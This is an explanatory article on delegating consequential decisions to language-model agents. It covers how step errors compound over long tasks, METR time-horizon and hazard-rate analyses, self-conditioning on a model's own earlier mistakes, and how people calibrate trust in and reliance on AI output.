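# Delegating consequential decisions to language models: how errors compound and how people calibrate their trust

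## What does it mean to delegate a consequential decision to a language model?

Delegating to a language model means giving it a task or a choice and using the result without redoing the work. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to text. A decision is consequential if it affects people other than the one who makes it, or if it is hard to undo. Contracts, medical advice and hiring recommendations usually involve such decisions. People now delegate them by asking a model single questions or by assigning it long jobs that take many actions. A mistake early in a long job can invalidate all the later work that depends on it. The person who receives the result also has to judge how much to trust it, often without the time or knowledge to check it.

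Both difficulties appeared in one small experiment. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a tool that predicts which employees will quit. The result was meant to inform a decision on whether to fund engineering work on the feature. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and all used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset had no record of who had actually left, as the researchers noted in the brief, so somebody had to construct a stand-in for "left the company" from other data. Given a single prompt, the assistant typically built the stand-in from the same columns that it then used to predict it. The prediction was circular, so the resulting accuracy of 0.90 or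 more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 notebooks had this fault, or 11 of the 15 that reached a trained model.

The bad choice came early and the code after it ran without errors, but the accuracy figures, the rankings of important factors and any recommendation were all flawed as a result. Two of the experts noticed the circularity in their own work, but none of the participants with little data-science expertise did. Two designers submitted notebooks that met every requirement for completeness, but they could not explain afterwards how their model worked. Ma and colleagues chose the task because it provokes this failure, and they allowed 30 minutes for an assignment that job applicants had several days to finish, so the rate of 11 in 20 does not estimate how often the failure happens at work. They also tested only one model.

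### Agents, steps and context

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as reading files, running code, searching the web or sending messages. After each action, it receives the result as text and uses it to choose the next action. Each round is a step, and the step error rate is the probability that a step goes wrong. If steps fail independently, the chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, so even small error rates matter in long jobs. The steps in the attrition task were not independent, though, because once the stand-in was circular, every later step could run perfectly and still be worthless.

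A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, up to a fixed limit. It holds the user's request, the files the agent has opened, the results of its actions and its own earlier output. The model normally has no other memory of the job. An early mistake therefore stays in the window, unmarked, and later steps can build on it.

A reasoning model, which vendors often call a "thinking" model, writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. They also report that in February 2026 systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. The model writes the intermediate text itself while working on a single reply, and nobody has checked it.

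How much an agent does between human messages varies widely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and some led to more than 100 actions. Anthropic also found that the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

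### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the model gives a person one piece of advice, and the person makes the decision. For example, a doctor describes a case, reads the suggested diagnosis, and chooses whether to accept it.

In a different arrangement, the person chooses a plan and the model carries it out. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* uses "delegated work" for this kind of case, where someone entrusts a model with many successive changes to a document, spreadsheet or codebase and does little checking between steps. The model's work can drift from the plan without the person noticing, and Microsoft's researchers found sparse errors that could accumulate over repeated edits. They designed their benchmark as a stress test, and they caution that commercial systems with built-in verification can do better.

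A model also makes choices within the task that nobody reviews. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received a hypothesis, a dataset and the quantity to estimate. They were completely free to decide how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which variables to control for and which statistical method to use. Each of these choices can change the estimate, and someone who reads only the final report may not know that the agent made them.

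A single job usually mixes all of these, and the people involved may be wrong about which one they are in. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The Claude Code sessions partly support this. According to a model that read the transcripts, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. But the two categories can be hard to separate. Building a stand-in label looks like execution, yet in the attrition task it determined whether the result meant anything.

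### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief about a system, and reliance is how the person uses its output. One can exist without the other. A lawyer may think a model's draft is probably sound and still rewrite it because her name goes on it. In the attrition experiment, participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who reported more trust beforehand were also more confident in their results afterward (a rank correlation of 0.68), but the graders did not find those results more complete or more valid.

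Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable the system is on the task at hand. The task matters because capabilities are "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it, meaning a system can manage a hard problem and fail an easier one. Someone who expects a model to be right nine times in ten may be well calibrated on tax questions but badly wrong about medical images.

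Relying on a single piece of advice has four possible outcomes. Suppose an insurance claims handler must approve or refuse 100 claims. A model recommends a decision on each claim and is correct on 80 of them.

| | Handler follows the advice | Handler rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 claims) | 72: correct reliance | 8: under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong (20 claims) | 15: over-reliance | 5: correct rejection |

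The over-reliance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the under-reliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision, so the handler gets 72 + 5 = 77 claims right. Following every recommendation unread would have given 80, three more, because the handler's review corrected five errors but introduced eight.

The review can still be useful, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If letting a model's error through does five times as much harm as overruling good advice, the handler's 15 missed errors and 8 wrong overrulings add up to 15 × 5 + 8 = 83 units of harm, compared with 100 for someone who follows all of the model's advice.

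Calibration alone would not have solved the handler's problem either. A colleague might know that the model is right 80% of the time and therefore follow it on a random 80% of the 100 claims. Her belief about the model is correct, but she gets only 68 claims right, 64 by following the model and 4 by overruling it, which is fewer than anyone so far. She also needs some way to tell which 20 recommendations are wrong.

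The table does not cover problems that the model never raised. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, includes both acting on wrong advice and missing problems the system did not flag. Unflagged problems are serious with agents because much of their output is finished work, with no separate recommendation to accept or reject.

### Judgments without a known answer

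All of these rates can be calculated only if someone can establish, at least afterwards, whether the advice was right. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis, but many professional judgments have no such test, as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) points out. In the paper's randomized trial, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options an analyst's agent favoured, and analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Neither option was an error, so following the agent could not count as over-reliance. In such cases, researchers can instead measure deference, meaning whether the person's answer changes when the agent's does.

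Data analysis can leave wide room for judgment. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) recounts how 73 research teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. In the paper's pilot study, 150 Claude Code agents independently tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one fund, and they disagreed much as human teams had. A person who delegates such an analysis to one agent gets only one of the possible answers, and may see no sign that another run would have produced a different one.

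Real tasks involve both kinds of question. In the attrition exercise, the circular label was a mistake, as any competent reviewer could have shown. Competent reviewers could still disagree about which proxy for leaving would have been reasonable.

### How common it is

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, estimates how often people bring consequential work to a model. It analyses 249,834 conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Claude itself sorted the conversations into four tiers, based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm an error would do. It assigned no tier to the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes. The last column below is calculated.

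| Tier | Example from the classifier's instructions | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | internal documentation | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | a client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High stakes | a regulatory filing | 12% | 8% |

Of the conversations that contained a task, 56% reached the consequential tier or higher, which is about 37% of all conversations. Anthropic's summary, "over half of Claude conversations", leaves out the restriction to conversations with a task. The bar for "consequential" is also fairly low. Shao and colleagues' worked examples for that tier include a speech for a school politics course. About 24% of legal and financial guidance conversations reached the stricter high-stakes tier, the largest share of any category.

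In 72% of conversations the human led and the model assisted, while in 18% the model worked with little or no human input. Users took the output verbatim in 21% of ephemeral conversations and 13% of high-stakes ones, and conversations grew from 6.5 turns in the ephemeral tier to 12.4 in the high-stakes tier. This is some evidence that people don't just paste in whatever they get, but weaker evidence that they check it. The classifier counts a conversation as human-led if the model needs human input to complete the task, which could include a tenant who types in the terms of a lease and takes the answer on faith. Outright rejection was rare in every tier, at 1 to 2%, and nobody knows how much of the output should have been rejected.

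The method's limits affect all these figures. The researchers saw only aggregates and could not read the Claude conversations to check the labels. They tuned each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Agreement with human labels started at 56%, and they revised the wording until it reached 100% on the same ten conversations. Anthropic reports that some of its partners' questions worked on WildChat, which leans towards casual use, but then gave misleading categories on Claude traffic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the tool's published accuracy figures come from questions about the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic had not validated judgments of model behaviour or of users' emotions. It is therefore largely unknown whether Claude can rate stakes or human control well. The tiers included a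 "not applicable" option, which lowers the risk that Claude found stakes where there were none.

The sample also excludes business customers and agents such as Claude Code. Because the data end with the chat, Shao and colleagues could not see whether a user later edited the contract, showed it to a lawyer or signed it. Their figures therefore count the consequential work that people bring to a chatbot, which is an upper bound on what those users delegated in the strict sense. For agents, Anthropic's Claude Code study measures stakes only indirectly, by estimating what the same work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The estimated value of the average session rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

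## How fast does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

An agent that takes ten or more actions per user message has to get many steps right in a row. The simplest estimate of its chance of success assumes that it has the same probability p of getting each step right, that errors at different steps are independent, and that it never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ.

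With p = 99%, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. With p = 99.9%, it completes the same task 90% of the time. The formula also gives the longest task the agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
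|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When the error rate per step is low, the longest task an agent has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.69 divided by that error rate, measured in steps. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

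People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used it to argue that models which write one word or word-fragment at a time will inevitably drift from a correct answer as the answer gets longer. If every error is fatal and the error rate never reaches zero, success does fall towards zero. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from assumptions like LeCun's but conclude that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time has a 50% horizon of one step. Doubling that to two steps takes 71% accuracy, and the next doublings take 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so each needs a smaller improvement than the one before. On a test made of single questions, progress would seem to stall near 100% while the length of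 task the model could finish kept doubling.

The arithmetic is right in both cases. The disagreement is about whether p can keep rising, and the formula doesn't settle that.

The formula pⁿ also assumes that steps fail independently and that any error ruins the job. In real jobs, steps often fail together. If an agent misunderstands one job in a hundred and does everything else perfectly, it still gets 99% of its steps right, but it finishes 99% of its 100-step jobs, far more than pⁿ predicts. Agents can also do better than pⁿ by recovering from some errors, such as when they see an error message and try something else. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model. GPT-4 failed by repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in only 2.

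The formula fits a list of separate items better than a job whose steps depend on each other. If a model decides 100 unrelated insurance claims with 99% accuracy, it has about a 37% chance of getting them all right, but on average it gets only one wrong. The average is more useful to most insurers, though the 37% matters if one bad decision spoils the whole batch.

### What "non-linear" can mean

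Warnings that errors grow "non-linearly" mix up claims that need different evidence. One claim is that the chance of completing n steps without an error, pⁿ, falls along a curve even when the accuracy of each step, p, stays the same. At 99% accuracy per step, the expected number of errors rises linearly, by one every hundred steps, but the chance of a flawless run falls from 100% to 37% over the first hundred steps and to 13% over the next hundred.

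Saying that an agent gets worse during a task is a stronger claim than saying that it fails more often on longer tasks. Suppose its error rate is 1% for the first 50 steps and 2% for the next 50. It then finishes 22% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the rate had stayed at 1%. The error rate could also fall during a task, for example if the difficult part comes first. Only measurement can show which happens, because the curve pⁿ assumes a constant error rate.

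Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A misspelt street name and a wrong digit in an account number are each one error, but the wrong digit may send the money to a stranger. In the attrition exercise, one choice of label made the rest of the notebook worthless. The formula pⁿ leaves out these differences because it counts every error as fatal to the task. An agent whose error rate falls during a job can still do most of its damage near the end, if that is when it sends the emails or makes the payments.

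### Measuring tasks in human time

Using the formula requires counting steps, but it is often unclear what a step is. An agent might fix the same bug in one long command or in thirty short ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

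Kwa and colleagues set out METR's method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A longer one, rated at eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals made over 800 attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in all, and researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that lacked a human attempt. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. The researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

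chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people new to the project. When METR compared groups on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" might therefore take a maintainer 24 minutes or less, so when people delegate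 work from their own projects, their own speed is a poor guide to whether it falls within the horizon.

METR also doesn't count a list of separate short tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could work on them in parallel. The steps in its long tasks depend on one another, as in debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent's horizon therefore doesn't indicate how many insurance claims the agent can process before making an error.

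### A half-life for agents

A 50% chance of success is too low for most consequential work. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons and found them four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. They could not confidently measure horizons for a 95% success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate. This means that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, where length is measured by how long the work would take a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. This is the continuous version of pⁿ. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

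The rule also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon must be about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70.

The measured ratios are mostly higher than 3.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's curves, and the slopes imply ratios of about 3.7 for o3 and 3.5 for GPT-5. These are the closest to Ord's prediction, but they don't mark a trend towards it. On METR's later and larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, nine of the ten most capable models in Zhao's analysis had slopes that imply a ratio of 4 or more. Agents that can do long tasks half the time are usually less dependable on medium-length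 tasks than a half-life would suggest.

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain for the newest models. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it acknowledged that the set had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models (METR, 2026). Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

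METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Both news accounts are second-hand, the week-long result is for checkable tasks, and the human times for the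 longest tasks are estimates.

Progress on ordinary work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses figures that OpenAI released about its own research tasks. It argues that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

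### Does the risk of failure fall as an agent goes on?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last. The Weibull model adds one number, k, to the constant-hazard model. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises over time if k is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as in a machine whose faults show up early. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. By Ord's account, most were around 0.6, and the figure for humans was about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards throughout the task, but k had hardly changed.

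Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which has mixed practical consequences. The table below shows the other horizons for an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, calculated under Ord's original model, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and METR's kind of curve with β = 0.8.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
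| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |

On an eight-hour task, the same agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard, 20% with the Weibull curve and 25% with METR's curve. A lower k therefore raises the chance of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, which are the tasks people would want to give the agent when they need reliability.

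In Hamilton's comparison, METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of 20. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". More of the same data would not help much. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, a perfect agent scores 99%.

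The problem with the retraction is that a curve of this kind can fall even when no individual task's hazard does. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 tasks. Half are easy for it, with a constant hazard of 0.1 an hour, so it has a 90% chance of getting through any given hour. The other half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2.0 an hour, which lowers that chance to 14%.

| | Easy tasks still on course | Hard tasks still on course | Total | Share that survived the latest hour |
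|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | |
| After 1 hour | 452 | 68 | 520 | 52% |
| After 2 hours | 409 | 9 | 418 | 80% |
| After 3 hours | 370 | 1 | 371 | 89% |

The agent is still on course after the first hour in 52% of the tasks, and in 80% of those it is still on course after the second. The rate rises because most of the hard tasks have failed by the end of the first hour and the remaining ones were easy from the start, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

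METR's evidence is also less direct than the table. The curve compares success rates on one-hour tasks with those on different tasks that take two hours. The data don't show whether an agent is still on course one hour into a two-hour task, so estimating a hazard from the curve requires assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks vary in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, six attempts would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to the odds on a particular job. For many jobs of that length, the agent will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and the person delegating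 the work may not know which. Trying again helps when a failure was bad luck, but it does little if the agent cannot do the task.

### What repeated runs can show

In Zhao's more precise version of the objection, if METR's curve has slope β, then k within a single task can be any value from β upwards. A curve with β = 0.8 could therefore come from tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise. Only a slope above 1 would rule out any of these, and the slope is 1 or less whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 6, which leave the question open however many tasks METR adds.

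Running each task several times can give a better test of whether the hazard is constant. If an agent has a constant hazard on a task, it is exactly as likely to succeed twice in a row at one hour's work as to succeed once at two hours' work. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true of a mix of them. In the example above, two independent runs of a one-hour task both succeed 42% of the time, the same rate as a single run of a two-hour task.

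Suppose instead that all the tasks were equally difficult and the hazard really did fall, so that 52% of single runs succeed at one hour and 42% at two hours. The single-run results would be the same as before, but two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed only 0.52 × 0.52 = 27% of the time. Running each task twice and checking how often the results agree can therefore distinguish the two cases.

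Zhao measures how many times longer a task must be for one run to be as likely to succeed as two runs of the original task are to both succeed. If the hazard is constant, this factor is 2. A larger factor points to a falling hazard and a smaller one to a rising hazard. The factor equals 2^(1/k), so it exceeds 2 when k is below 1.

The data came from METR's public records of individual runs, 41,629 in the older Time Horizon 1.0 release and 24,008 in 1.1, with some overlap. Zhao found no model in either release for which the 95% confidence interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so the repeated runs showed no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a decline, which does not show that there is none.

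Some results for the most capable models pointed the other way. Five models in the older release, including o3 and GPT-5, had 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. For all five, the interval lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. For this result, Zhao compared only runs that started in separate batches, because runs launched together can fail together for reasons such as a server fault, which would look like a rising hazard. In the newer release, this comparison was possible for five of the ten leading models and gave the same result for three of those five.

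That finding depends on assumptions that nobody has checked. Zhao's method assumes that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, apart from their length, that METR's curve has the right shape, and that runs in different batches are independent. The finding also depends on the human times used. When Zhao kept only the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 1. Even if the numbers are right, they have two possible explanations. The agent's risk of failure may grow during a task, perhaps because errors compound, or a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for the agent from the outset.

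The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The mixture above is enough to show, without relying on either, that METR's curve cannot establish a declining hazard, so Ord's retraction claimed more than the fits could support. The evidence for a rising hazard is much more fragile, and it covers no models released after early 2026.

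Researchers would have to give an agent the same task at several lengths, several times each, to find out whether the hazard rises or falls as a task goes on. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are on long tasks. For now, someone who needs a 99% success rate cannot work out a safe task length from a published 50% horizon.

### Counting the steps directly

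Artificial tasks avoid the problem of measuring length in human time, because the experimenter sets the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks of 2 to 32 steps and analysed 10,664 runs. Six were open models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). All nine date from 2025 or earlier.

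In three of the four kinds of task, the model received a series of instructions and had to report the result at the end. The same model could succeed reliably on one task and almost always fail on another with the same number of steps. "Refchain" asked it to follow one variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractions, and the strongest models lost the least accuracy on this task as the series got longer. "Ledger" asked it to keep several account balances up to date, and success fell moderately for most models. Success fell most steeply on "Cipher", a sequence of edits to a short string, where an early mistake corrupts everything after it.

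Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each combination of model and task: a geometric curve like pⁿ, a sudden drop at some length, and a straight line. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations, and the rest showed a sudden drop.

The remaining task, "ToolQA", came closest to an agent's work. The model had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain, and it could see each link only after inspecting the one before. The table shows the success rates for five of the models, along with a predicted 16-step rate calculated from the 8-step result using pⁿ.

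| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | pⁿ prediction for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rates of the three large open models fell much faster between 8 and 16 steps than they would with a constant error rate per step. A team that tested Qwen2.5-72B only on tasks of up to four steps would have seen it succeed every time. But the figures are noisy. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 attempts, and one small model did better at 16 steps than at 4.

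Some of Mittal's summary claims do not match the paper's own numbers. According to the text, eight of the nine models had perfect or near-perfect success on the two-step ToolQA task, but the table shows seven. The paper also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 61%, while the geometric law gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Averaging many separate curves, some nearly flat, could produce a number like 42%, for the same reason that easy tasks dominated the survivors in the mixture above, but the paper does not describe such a calculation. Its projections for real benchmarks are best ignored. The general pattern of decline is more credible, but only for these models. Sinha and colleagues had already found that GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, could complete more than 2,100 steps of a simple addition task in a single reply.

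Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text caused the decline. In one condition, the model received the same instructions over the same number of turns, but with most of the earlier conversation removed. Success fell faster than with the full history. When all the instructions arrived in a single message, success was lower overall but declined at about the same rate. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline. However, the first condition also removed the model's record of its own work, so its faster decline doesn't rule out the possibility that long histories also reduce success.

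Within the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, which would conflict with the constant hazard that a geometric law assumes. But the hazard may not be rising, because if a step counts as wrong whenever it starts from a wrong balance, accuracy will fall through a run even when the model makes new mistakes at a steady rate. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each update only against the state just before it, whether or not that state was correct. Accuracy still declined in the models they tested without reasoning.

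## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

When Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, accuracy still fell over a run. The growing length of the conversation could explain this decline by itself, but earlier mistakes could also be causing new ones. If they are, an early error does more harm than a late one, and doubling the number of steps can make the damage much more than twice as large.

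### A bound from imitation learning

Researchers studied this problem before today's language models existed, in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain almost no examples of a car halfway off the road, because a good driver rarely ends up there. If the program steers slightly wrong, it reaches a situation it hasn't learned to handle, and it will probably steer wrong again.

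Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Their task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert meets, the program errs with an average probability of ε. They proved that

expected cost of the program ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT²

The number of wrong steps can grow with T², where T is the number of steps in the task, because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps that the mistake can affect. Suppose a program has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step wrong from then on. It gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

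The bound describes the worst case, because it assumes nothing about the program's ability to recover. A program that always recovers within k steps has an extra cost of roughly kεT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Even without recovery, the quadratic growth has to stop eventually, since the total cost over T steps cannot exceed T. In the example, the hazard stays at 0.1% until the first mistake, so the cost can grow with the square of the task's length even if the risk of a first mistake never rises.

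Language models fit this picture only in part. They first learn to continue text written by people, but in use they continue text that they partly wrote themselves, so they can end up in situations their training did not cover. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results on output they produce themselves. This exposes them to their own mistakes, a use of reinforcement learning that Sinha and colleagues trace back to 2015. The bound gives the worst case for a learner without such practice, and experiments are needed to find out how close a given model comes to it.

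### Planting mistakes in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word was worth −64, the right answer was −7. The researchers supplied both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only had to carry out the steps.

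The first part of the experiment tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, released in 2025, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Their accuracy fell when they had to keep a running total, and it fell faster when they also had to look up each number.

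To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, where every history was the same length, so length could not explain differences in accuracy between histories. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which points to an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

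The driving program fails because it is in an unfamiliar place, but the proposed explanation for the language model's further errors is that it has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a long run of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

Larger models handled the task's length much better. When the history contained no errors, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

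Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on, by contrast, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the model work through each turn afresh. Asking a model without this training to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models still got worse as the history contained more errors, although it is hard to construct a false history in which the reasoning matches the answers.

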